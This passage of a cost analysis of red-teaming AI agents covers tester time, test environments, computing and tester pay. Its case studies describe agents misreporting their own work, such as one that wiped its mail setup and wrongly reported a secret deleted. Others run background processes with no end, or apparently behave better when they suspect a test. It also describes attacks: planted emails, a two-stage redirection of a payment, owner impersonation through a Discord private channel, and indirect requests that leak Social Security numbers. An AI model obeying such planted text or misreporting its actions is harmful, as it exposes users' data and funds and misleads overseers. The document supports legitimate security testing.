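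Running trials in parallel increases a tester's hourly rate only until the tester is always busy. Suppose a trial takes *r* minutes to run unattended and *a* minutes of the tester's attention. A tester who handles one trial at a time completes 60/(*r* + *a*) per hour. With about 1 + *r*/*a* trials in progress, the tester no longer has to wait, and the rate reaches its maximum of 60/*a* per hour.

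The example below uses the 15-minute run from *cua-speedrun* and two of the reading times above. It assumes five minutes to prepare an attack and excludes write-up time. It combines studies of different tasks, so it shows how the quantities interact but doesn't describe any actual campaign.

| | Quick check | Fuller reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the attack (assumed) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Agent runs | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
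| Read and judge | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Elapsed time per trial | 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Attended time per trial | 9 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Trials per hour, one at a time | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Trials per hour, in parallel | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Trials in progress needed to reach that rate | 2.7 | 1.6 |

With quick checks, three trials at a time are enough to keep the tester fully occupied. With fuller reading, two are enough, and the attended time is close to the 24 minutes assumed for the invented agent campaign in the first section. Once the tester is fully occupied, a faster agent saves no labour. With fuller reading, the tester could complete only 2.4 trials an hour even if the run took 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes.

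People who work with agents don't seem to run many at once. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven technical staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimated attended time by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed something, counting each window once even if several agents were running. Six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at a time, and the seventh averaged 2.32. The staff were writing software in January 2026, but testers with a queue of prepared attacks might run more agents at once.

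The parallel rates assume that the tester can prepare the next attack before seeing the result of the last one. Often this isn't possible, because a person's main advantage over a fixed list of attacks is the ability to adapt. If each of ten versions of an attack depends on how the agent responded to the previous one, the series takes four hours even with quick checks, although the tester is only needed for 90 minutes of that. The tester could work on a second series against another scenario while waiting, but nobody has measured how much time testers lose by switching between the two.

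Direct attacks leave even less free time, since the tester plays the user and has to reply whenever the agent stops. A trial that the tester meant to leave unattended can also stall if the agent asks a question, and it may then spend most of its time waiting for an answer. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

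### How many runs it takes to see a behaviour once

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.3, the chance is 88% with six runs and 92% with seven, so at least seven runs are needed for a 90% chance.

The next table compares chats with agent runs, assuming that a chat takes one minute and a run takes 20. The chat time is close to the Singapore figure, and the run time is close to GPT-6 Astra's 21 minutes on long tasks.

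| Probability per run | Runs for 90% confidence | One-minute chats | Twenty-minute agent runs, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 0.3 | 7 | 7 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1 | 22 | 22 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.05 | 45 | 45 minutes | 15 hours |

The last column overstates the burden on the tester. The tester doesn't need to adapt the attack between repeats, so all seven runs can take place at once in seven copies of the environment and finish in 20 minutes. Reading them at four minutes each takes 28 minutes, which is four times as long as the seven chats rather than twenty times. If a script picks out the successes, about two on average, reading takes about eight minutes. But if each run takes 20 minutes to read, the tester spends 2 hours 20 minutes reading, as long as it would take to do the runs one after another.

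A tester with only one copy of the environment can do the runs one at a time and stop at the first success. For *p* = 0.3 and a maximum of seven runs, this takes about three runs on average, or an hour of elapsed time. It uses less computing than seven parallel runs but takes longer.

A behaviour that occurs in a fifth of runs has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of seven runs, so testers who report an attack as unsuccessful should state how many times they ran it.

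### Shortcuts and what they hide

Most ways of speeding up a trial remove part of it. A prefilled transcript, like those in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, starts the agent at the point where it encounters the attack. The tester doesn't have to wait for the earlier steps, but can't see whether the agent would have reached the attack on its own. For example, an agent that sorts mail by subject line might never open the planted email.

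Testers can get a similar saving by letting the agent work normally, taking a snapshot midway and starting every trial from there. The agent then continues from a state it actually reached, provided that the snapshot includes its conversation history as well as the machine. However, every trial shares the same events up to the snapshot. Suppose an agent opens the planted email in 40% of full runs and obeys it in 30% of those. From a snapshot taken just after it opens the email, the attack works 30% of the time, so seven runs give at least a 90% chance of seeing it succeed once. From the real starting point, the attack works 12% of the time, and reaching the same chance takes 19 runs. The snapshot is useful for studying why the agent obeys, but testers who report the 30% rate as the risk to users would overstate it.

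Simulated tools reply quickly, need little resetting and can't send anything to a real person. But they don't show what the real service would have done. A mail provider's filter might have blocked the planted email before the agent saw it, or a payment site might have asked for a second confirmation. Small differences in timing can also change what an agent does. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2–3 seconds to less than 30 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra then needed more steps and took 99 seconds per task instead of 90, because screenshots sometimes arrived before a menu or dialogue box had opened.

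Automatic checks of tool calls save the most attention, since nobody has to open the trajectory to learn whether the agent emailed a contract it was forbidden to share. But a check finds only what its author anticipated, so if the agent pastes the contract into a shared document instead, the check records a failed attack. It also misses near successes that would help the tester improve the next version of the attack, such as when the agent drafts the email and then deletes it.

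A failed check doesn't show why the attack failed. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one agent refused the task in 10% of attempts, while another set off the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. These tests measured ability, but the same can happen in red-teaming. If the provider's filter stops the run, the trial tests the filter and gives very little evidence of how the agent would have behaved.

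Software can also do some of the reading. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that summarises what the agent did in a long run, with links to the original record. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes ready-made scanners that search transcripts for refusals, failed commands and signs that the agent suspected a test. Those signs are useful to red-teamers because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

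These tools also make mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used scanners to find real problems that random reading would probably have missed, but the scanners' performance varied with the benchmark, the type of problem and the model reading the transcripts. In Pisupati and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with the best model about the location of an error 88% of the time and about the explanation 65% of the time. They saw only trajectories in which a model had flagged something, so these figures don't show how many errors the models missed. A red team that reads only flagged runs can't tell what its tool missed either, and the simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs in full.

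## What the test environment and the agent's computing cost

In the cost identity, E is the one-off cost of building the environment and c is the computing cost of each trial. Resetting the environment is also a recurring cost, which the invented campaigns in the first section include in the tester's attended time.

### What builders charge

Building an environment means getting the accounts and tools to work, planting data in them, and writing a check that detects success. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform of simulated services for attacking agents, where each task has roughly these parts. A configuration file sets the agent's instructions and tools, a script fills the accounts with material such as personal email, and a check inspects the environment afterwards, for example to see whether a forbidden payment went through.

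Most published prices come from a related market, where AI developers buy copies of websites and office software to train their agents in. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy these environments. They cite the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, which reports that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT agent. One interviewee said a high-quality copy of a complex product like the office chat service Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks, each with its own success check, mostly cost $200 to $2,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four or five times as much as those who share.

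A red team might pay less than this for its success checks, because a tester who reads every result can manage with a cruder check. Training needs stricter checks because a model will exploit any flaw in them, and sellers told Barber and Denain that removing the flaws takes many rounds of work. Saving money on the website is riskier. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that the market is full of buggy copies of websites, hastily written with AI. If a button on the site does nothing, an attack that should have worked looks like a failure, and the tester may spend half an hour on the trajectory before finding out why.

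Chen and colleagues report labour hours, which is rare. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours over 20 months, and used $120,000 in computing credits, to produce more than 50 environments and 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. The average is 2.4 hours and $18 in credits per task, or about $162 per task with labour at $60 an hour and $377 at $150 an hour. The hours also include reviewing attacks written by an automated attacker, so the environments alone must have cost less, but the published total doesn't separate the two. The platform is openly available, so another red team could use the environments without paying to build them, though it would still have to write scenarios for its own product.

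Ordinary software can also provide much of the test environment. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a small software firm, runs existing programs on its own servers. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), these include GitLab for code and RocketChat for messages, already filled with data, and language models play the agent's colleagues. A team that only needs a working office chat can install one instead of commissioning a $300,000 copy of Slack. The tasks took more human effort, with ten working software engineers helping to write and refine the 69 that concern software.

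Language models can now write much of the planted data too. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that expands a short specification of a business into a simulated organisation with staff, mail, chat, calendars and files. The generator works out each task's expected result from the organisation's records, and it rejects a build if a task relies on a document that has no matching data. For red-teaming, someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

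Whoever builds the environment may also influence what the testers find. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that two experts can build substantially different environments for the same task. To study this, its researchers reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and had two industry experts each select files from it for the same eight tasks. In a red-team exercise, one builder might put a confidential contract in a folder the agent opens every day, while another might put it in an archive. The same attack could then succeed in only one of the environments.

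### Spreading the cost over trials

In this invented example, the prices for the site and the scenarios come from the ranges above. A team buys a mock website for $20,000. Each campaign has 80 trials in four scenarios, and each scenario costs $1,000 for its planted data and success check. Each trial costs $24 in tester time and $2 in computing, as in the first section's agent campaign.

| Campaigns sharing the site | Trials | Site, per trial | Scenarios, per trial | Tester and computing, per trial | Total per trial |
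|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | $250 | $50 | $26 | $326 |
| 10 | 800 | $25 | $50 | $26 | $101 |
| 100 | 8,000 | $2.50 | $50 | $26 | $78.50 |

Most of the saving comes from sharing the site across the first ten campaigns. By then the scenarios cost twice as much per trial as the site, and sharing the site more widely doesn't reduce their cost. If all ten campaigns reused the same four scenarios, the scenarios would cost $5 per trial and the total would fall to $56. Reusing scenarios makes sense for checking whether a new version of the agent still has old weaknesses, but less so for finding new ones, since testers would be going over the same ground.

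Public competitions are an extreme case of this reuse. The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge had 44 hand-built scenarios and 1.8 million attempts. Even at $2,000 per scenario, the top of the usual range, building them would have cost about five cents per attempt.

Resetting the test environment by hand adds the same cost to every trial. If a tester paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to restore the accounts, resetting adds $10 per trial, or $8,000 over 800 trials. A script that restores a saved state might take 20 hours to write, at a cost of $1,200, and would pay for itself after 120 trials. Chen and colleagues built DTap so that every environment can return to any saved state and many isolated copies can run at once.

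### Six agents on live services

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead attacked agents that were using real services. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. Each agent had an isolated virtual machine with its own storage, an email account, and access to the chat platform Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

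This avoided the need to build mock services, but getting the agents to work took a lot of labour. Setting up the email accounts required "significant human assistance". The researchers installed missing components by hand, including ones for the browser tool and the mail program. When they couldn't fix a problem by chatting with an agent, they used a separate coding agent on its machine, which usually worked better. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, and some agents had no working ones for the first few days. A new version of OpenClaw fixed part of this problem, but the researchers installed it during the study, so early and late attacks had slightly different targets.

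After setup, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them. Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches and describe eleven case studies, plus five failed attempts. In one of these failed attempts, an agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands. The team did not record every failure, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

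The case on sensitive information had four steps:

1. The researchers created a new agent, Jarvis, to look after the mailbox of a fictional owner.
2. They planted emails containing private details, including a bank account number and a Social Security number. Some of this they did by telling the agent to write to invented people. When it declined to send certain details, a person sent them manually.
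3. A researcher posing as an outsider with an urgent project asked for a list of recent emails and then for their contents. Jarvis had refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but it handed over the full email that contained it.
4. The researcher checked how much had leaked by asking Jarvis to go over its answer again. The first list had six emails. The second had 18, including one with another person's secret.

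Only the third step is an attack. The first two set up the environment, and a script could repeat them for every trial in a mock inbox. The fourth step shows why judging a result takes effort. A tester who had stopped at the first list would have missed two-thirds of the emails.

In another case, a researcher emailed an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own mail setup and reported the secret gone. To reset the agent, the owner had to reinstall by hand a mail setup that had taken a long time to get working the first time. He also found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

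Other attacks left damage that was harder to see. Routine requests led agents to start background programs that had no stopping point and kept running after the conversation had turned to other things. In another case, a researcher impersonating the owner got an agent to delete the files that held its memory and instructions. Someone would have to find the stray programs and restore the files before the next trial, or the next tester would be attacking an agent that the previous trial had altered.

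Shapira and colleagues don't report how many hours the testers worked, so any figure for hours per finding depends on an assumption. If each of the twenty testers spent five hours, the total is 100 hours, or about 9 per case study. If each spent 40 hours, half their working time for two weeks, it is 800 hours, or about 73 per case study. At $60 an hour, the cost is roughly $550 to $4,400 per case study. Volunteers with other jobs probably worked closer to the lower number of hours, though some attacks were slow. In one, an agent spent over an hour agreeing to leave a Discord server before its owner stepped in.

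Every 40 hours of setup adds nearly 4 more hours per case study. The number of findings is also uncertain. One of the eleven case studies is about two agents helping each other, and another took place after the two weeks had ended. Dividing by the ten reported breaches instead gives 10 to 80 hours per breach. Ten is a minimum, so the actual time per breach could be lower.

### Which failures each kind of environment can reveal

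| Environment | Building | Resetting | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools with fixed replies | Scripts and sample data; no published price | Almost free | Whether the agent obeys a planted instruction | Harm that depends on an earlier action |
| Mock websites and self-hosted software | About $20,000 for a simple site, about $300,000 for a complex one, less with existing software | Quick with a saved state | Harm that builds up over several actions | Anything the builder didn't copy |
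| Live services | Little to build, but hours of setup | Often by hand, sometimes impossible | Failures involving identity, long-term memory and other people | Rare failures, because repeating a trial is slow |

Tools with fixed replies are the cheapest option, but they hide attacks that work in stages. In one of DTap's attacks, a planted email gets the agent to change the user's emergency contact, and a planted chat message tells it to send a deposit to the emergency contact. Neither instruction looks alarming alone. A tool with fixed replies would keep returning the original contact, so the deposit would go to the right person and the attack would appear to fail. A mock service that stores the change would show the money going to the attacker.

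Mock services are limited because they behave only as their builders expected. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed because the account's user number hadn't changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted it and began to follow orders. Several people had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before anyone found this route. A builder could easily add private channels and display names to a mock chat service, but might not think to do so before seeing the attack. Similarly, if the wiped mail setup had used a mock inbox that kept only one copy of each message, deleting it locally would really have deleted it, and Ash's report would have been true.

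Live services also cause problems unrelated to the attack, and a trial that ends because of one still costs as much as any other. One agent's replies kept breaking off with an "unknown error" when it dealt with politically sensitive topics, apparently because of the model provider. In another case, an unrelated account suspension stopped Ash from posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

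The more serious objection to live testing is that it can cause real harm. Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent. In a later test, an impersonator got it to email a fabricated accusation to its contacts, and within minutes people were asking what was going on. Most of those contacts were colleagues who could be told the truth. If an agent had access to a customer list or a bank account, a reset could not undo its actions.

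It makes sense to use a small live test to discover failures and a mock environment to measure them. Once someone had found the private-channel weakness, for example, a team could add private channels to a mock chat service and run the attack fifty times. At the prices Barber and Denain quote, the extra scenario would probably cost between $200 and $2,000, less than the tester time for fifty live trials if each took an hour.

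### What the agent's computing costs

The best recent prices for long runs come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test whether a model can break into a well-defended system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. This was a capability test rather than red-teaming of safeguards, since AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was trying to make them misbehave. The prices are still useful because a long run uses computing whatever its purpose.

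*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. All three work out to roughly $10 per hour. The $50 covers model usage, and the medians probably do too, so the servers that hosted the network would cost extra.

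The price-comparison site ModelIndex.ai lists OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). Cached input, which the system has recently processed and stored, costs $0.40 per million tokens. The cached price matters a great deal for agents because each step sends the model the whole history again.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps, writing 300 tokens and getting 1,200 back from its tools at each step. By the end it has written 15,000 tokens, but the model has read about 2.1 million, nearly all of them repeats. The run costs about $2 with caching and about $17 without it. At the hourly rate from Zero Energy, a fifteen-minute run costs about $2.70, which is close to the cached figure. The $2 in the invented agent campaign is therefore realistic for a short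 run if caching works. A tester who edits something near the start of the history between trials would lose most of the benefit of caching on the first step, because everything after the edit counts as new.

At $60 an hour, a tester's time costs $1 a minute. A short run costs about $2, the same as two minutes of that time and far less than a careful reading of the trajectory. The median Zero Energy run costs $168, the same as 2 hours 48 minutes of a tester's time. If a red team tested an agent on such a long job, computing could easily cost more than the tester, especially with repeated runs. Seven runs, enough for a 90% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 30% of runs, would cost $14 for the short job and $1,176 for the long one.

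Saving the agent's state partway through can reduce that cost. If the attack plays no part in the first 14 hours, the team can pay for those hours once, at about $153, and then run the last 1.4 hours seven times at about $15 each, for a total of about $260. All seven runs then share one history, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

Some computing costs don't belong to any single trial. OpenClaw wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check for work. For six agents over two weeks, that comes to about 4,000 wake-ups, whether or not anyone is testing, though many of them never happened in *Agents of Chaos*. Language models that play colleagues or judge results also add to the cost.

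Even for Zero Energy, people's time probably cost more than computing. Constantin reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. One person working full time for that long would spend about 800 hours, or $48,000 at $60 an hour, and AISI also had help from the security firm SpecterOps. The 23 completed runs by the two successful models cost roughly $6,700, if the medians are typical. AISI found that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it intended.

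## What testers are paid

In the first section's invented campaigns, a tester's hour (*w* in the cost identity) costs $60. Developers can pay people by the hour or by the task, buy a complete test from a contractor, fund the prizes for a contest, or offer a bounty for a successful attack. Most of these arrangements don't set an hourly price. Because most attacks fail, it matters a great deal who pays for the failures.

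| Arrangement | What earns the money | Who bears the cost of failed effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly or task pay | Doing the work | The developer |
| Contractor engagement | Delivering the test, whatever it finds | The developer, up to the agreed price |
| Prize pool | Scoring higher or sooner than others | Mostly the participants |
| Bounty | A success that meets the terms | The testers, unless the developer rewards partial success |

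### Hourly and task pay

Job advertisements are the main public evidence on hourly pay. Claru's advertisement, *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026), offers $35 to $45 an hour for part-time work testing models against a list of known failure modes. Claru also has its testers log failed attacks as "valuable negative evidence", so the developer gets a record of the failures it pays for.

Most other offers are higher. OpenTrain's *AI Red Teaming and Prompt Injection Security Expert* lists $50 to $90. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, offered $50 to $111 for attacking both models and agents in *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026). It also offered $48 to $62 on Canada's government job bank for similar work by speakers of English and Swedish. These are advertised ranges, so they don't show what anyone earned, and they exclude whatever the recruiter charges the developer.

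Penetration testers have some of the same skills. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten of them with an AI system called ARTEMIS on a university network. Each tester received a flat fee of $2,000 for about ten hours, or roughly $200 an hour. But when Lin and colleagues compare the cost of people and AI, they use $60 an hour for a professional, which is the average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034 divided by 2,080 working hours a year.

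The $60 hourly rate excludes benefits, holidays, equipment and time between projects. The $200 rate had to be high enough to attract experienced outsiders to a very short job. A developer with its own red team will probably pay more than $60, and one that hires outside experts for a few days may pay closer to $200. At $150 an hour, the hypothetical agent campaign would cost $1,065 per finding instead of $795. The chat campaign's cost per finding would more than double, from $231 to $501, because most of it is tester time.

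### A complete test from a contractor

Toloka's advertisement *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours* gives a price of $720 for testing a workplace assistant that could search documents, send email and open support tickets. Testers spent about four hours on eight categories of attack, such as extracting passwords and misusing the email tool, and made at least three attempts in each. The price works out to $90 per category and at most $30 per attempt. In one successful attack, the assistant refused a request but named the file it was protecting. The tester then asked it to verify that file's contents, and it did.

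Toloka estimates that the same test would take a day and cost $1,000 to $1,300 with the customer's own engineer or $1,500 to $2,000 with a security consultant. Over eight hours, that is $125 to $163 an hour for the engineer and $188 to $250 for the consultant. The consultant's rate is close to what Lin and colleagues paid, so it isn't obviously inflated. But these are a vendor's estimates of what its competitors charge, and a consultant who spends a day on one agent may do more than 24 short attacks.

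The price also leaves out some of the work. Before the testers started, the project team described the agent, approved a test plan and tried two categories itself. Afterwards, it reviewed every result by hand. If a customer spent three hours on this work at $60 an hour, the total would rise by a quarter, to $900. The testers attacked only through the assistant's normal interface, so the $720 doesn't cover planting emails or web pages for the agent to read, which needs a prepared environment.

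Toloka doesn't report how many of the eight categories its testers broke, so the price per broken category could be anywhere from $90, if they broke all eight, to $720, if they broke only one. The 302 security specialists in the advertisement matched the project's filters, but the number who took part is unknown, so the $720 can't be converted into an hourly rate.

Longer engagements cost far more. In late 2025, Trajectory Labs advertised a two-month, full-time contract at $50 to $80 an hour to attack a leading AI developer's unreleased products. Two months is about 350 working hours, so the tester would earn roughly $17,500 to $28,000. The developer would pay more than that, to cover Trajectory Labs' overheads and profit.

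### Prize pools

Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 of the almost 2,000 people in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge. The prizes totaled $171,800, an average of about $86 per participant or $1,067 per winner.

The winners' shares were also very unequal. The top ten on the leaderboard won about $53,700 in total, 31% of the pool, while the other 151 winners averaged $782. Many of those 151 must have received much less, because Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules set aside $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to succeed.

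The top five testers each had 924 successes, but their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262, or from about $4 to $10 per success. The tester in fourth place won the most. The leader won $7,332, but only $2,000 of it was for overall rank, because there were also prizes for speed and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario.

Microsoft offered a smaller prize pool, $10,000, for its contest on attacking an email assistant. With 621 registered participants, that came to about $16 each. Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to beat a defence and for beating defences that few others could. This scoring shifts prize money from repeated findings to new ones.

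Besides money, participants may be competing for jobs or reputation. The top ten in the 2025 challenge got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. *Introducing the Gray Swan AI Proving Ground* (2025) reports that Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from among its contestants and paid out over $370,000 in prizes. A developer with no jobs or reputation to offer might need a bigger prize pool to attract the same effort. Small winnings may also be delayed, since the rules in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a later contest, withheld payment until a participant's total winnings passed $100.

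### Converting a prize pool into an hourly wage

Converting the 2025 pool into an hourly wage requires an assumption about how long each of the 1.8 million attempts took. One starting point is a public chat contest described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which participants tried to get past the filters protecting its model Claude. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on about 300,000 chat interactions, or 44 seconds per interaction. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four winners, which averages $15 an hour across all participants' time. The $30,000 it originally announced would have averaged $8 an hour.

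The table applies several assumed times to the 2025 challenge. The hours per person assume 2,000 participants.

| Assumed time per attempt | Total hours | Hours per person | Implied wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5,000 | 2.5 | $34.36 |
| 44 seconds | 22,000 | 11 | $7.81 |
| 1 minute | 30,000 | 15 | $5.73 |
| 3 minutes | 90,000 | 45 | $1.91 |

The implied hourly wage is inversely proportional to the assumed time per attempt, so if the time is off by a factor of three, the wage is too. The average would have reached $60 an hour only if each attempt had taken less than six seconds.

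Three minutes per attempt is probably too high an estimate. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 50 people made about 88% of the chats. If the 2025 challenge was as uneven, its 50 busiest participants would have had to work an average of almost 1,600 hours each at that pace, in a 30-day month that has only 720 hours. Even at one minute per attempt, they would have averaged more than 17 hours a day. Either the work was spread more evenly or the typical attempt took well under a minute of a person's time, perhaps because people reused old attacks with small changes or kept several chats open at once. An average wage between $8 and $34 an hour seems most likely, but nobody recorded how long participants worked.

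The average also doesn't show what the best participants earned. Suppose the person who won $9,262, with 924 successes, spent 44 seconds on each attempt. If one attempt in 29 succeeded, the rate for the whole contest, that person worked about 330 hours and earned $28 an hour. If one in five succeeded, they worked about 56 hours and earned $164 an hour. The contest could therefore have paid a few people well and everyone else almost nothing.

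The low average wage saved the sponsors money. If each attempt took 44 seconds, hiring people at $60 an hour for the same effort would have cost $1.32 million, nearly eight times the prize pool. If each took ten seconds, it would have cost $300,000, less than twice the pool.

### Bounties

A bounty can leave testers unpaid if they fail, but some developers pay for partial success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic programme in which 183 active testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one technique that would make a chat model answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, scaled by the number of questions answered. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about hours worked.

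Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Average pay was therefore about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 across that interval. Even with partial rewards, this is less than the lowest hourly rate in the job advertisements.

Successful testers can earn much more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic later raised the top reward to between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, and eventually shifted money away from attacks that answered fewer questions. Against one set of filters, testers found four jailbreaks that answered every question, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against a stronger set they found one, which took 100 hours. A $25,000 reward would come to $926 an hour for 27 hours' work and $250 an hour for 100, not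 counting the time of testers who failed.

OpenAI has offered similar sums for universal jailbreaks of its agents. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first prompt that worked on five questions in Codex Desktop, its coding application. Although both products are agents, testers only had to extract answers from a clean chat, so they didn't need to plant data or check what the agent had done in someone's account.

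Only the first success earns the main reward, so a tester has to consider competitors as well as the model. Someone who could earn $75 an hour elsewhere gives up $7,500 by spending 100 hours on the problem. Ignoring any smaller award for partial success, a $25,000 bounty makes up for those lost earnings only if the chance of winning is at least 30%. If the attempt takes 27 hours, a chance of about 8% is enough.

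OpenAI's announcements of these programmes don't mention any winners, and testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their findings. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Either nobody had won GPT-5.5's first prize by then, or OpenAI had become willing to pay for more than one jailbreak.

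Bounties for hijacking agents have lower limits, and some payouts have been reported. OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty, which has the 50% reproducibility rule, in March 2026. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and a report must recommend fixes to earn it. Quinn counted two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch (*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*).

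By the time *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum some months later, OpenAI's programme had paid six rewards. The average over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. If the four later rewards were all $250, the programme had paid out $2,000 in total. For comparison, Google's bounty programmes paid 632 people in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). The forum post gives robust products as the most likely reason for OpenAI's low total, but also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is reluctant to pay.

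Pay may be part of the explanation. At $60 an hour, the minimum reward of $250 pays for a little over four hours, enough for ten trials if each takes the 25 minutes of attended time estimated earlier for a fuller reading. Showing that an attack works at least half the time could use up most of those trials before the tester has written the report. Anyone who expects the minimum reward would do better with hourly work, unless they find the weakness by accident.

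### Whether agent skills cost more

Testing an agent requires skills that chat testers often don't need. A tester with a web security background will know where an outsider can place text that the agent will read, and what the agent's account permissions allow it to do. Knowing the agent's field helps testers judge the result. For example, they may need to understand insurance claims to recognise that an agent has approved an improper one. Testers also have to read logs well enough to tell a successful attack from an ordinary malfunction.

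The advertisements don't show that these skills raise hourly pay. Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* offers $60 to $90 an hour for finding failures of any kind in complex, multi-step tasks. Candidates need Python, at least a year of relevant experience, and a postgraduate science degree or equivalent experience. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 an hour for writing adversarial prompts, and requires a bachelor's degree and five years' experience. The midpoints are $75 and $77. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt-writing job requires more experience and is freelance, while the multi-step job is regular employment, for which the employer also pays payroll taxes.

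The multi-step job takes longer per task. Mercor expects each task to take one or two days, which is 7 to 14 hours at 35 hours a week, or $420 to $1,260 per task. A higher cost per finding for agents could come entirely from the extra hours.

Differences between testers may matter more than differences in pay. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study each received $2,000 but found between 3 and 13 valid weaknesses, so the cost per weakness ranged from $154 to $667. Some of that spread was probably luck, and some weaknesses were more serious than others. If the spread partly reflects skill, paying more for a better tester makes particular sense when the environment is expensive. Suppose one tester costs twice as much as another and finds twice as many weaknesses in the same time. Hiring the better tester would cut the cost per finding by 11% in the invented chat campaign, from $231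 to $206, and by 39% in the agent campaign, from $795 to $488. The saving is larger in the agent campaign because the $6,000 cost of the environment would be spread over twenty findings instead of ten.

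## Findings per expert hour in tests by developers and government institutes

Developers also bring in small teams of experts to attack a named product, and government institutes run similar tests by agreement with the developers. Hours per finding should be easy to calculate for these small teams, but developers and institutes rarely publish both the hours worked and the number of findings.

### ChatGPT agent and biological misuse

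OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It can operate a web browser, run code and read files from connected accounts such as Google Drive. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), people red-teamed it for two risks, prompt injection and biological misuse. Almost all the published numbers are about biological misuse.

For the biological tests, OpenAI worked with sixteen people who had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had taken part in its earlier red-teaming. They used a pre-release version through the ordinary web interface, with early versions of the safeguards active. Each tester picked a scoring sheet based on a possible route to a weapon and tried to get the highest score. When testers believed one or more conversations added up to something unsafe, they submitted them for review.

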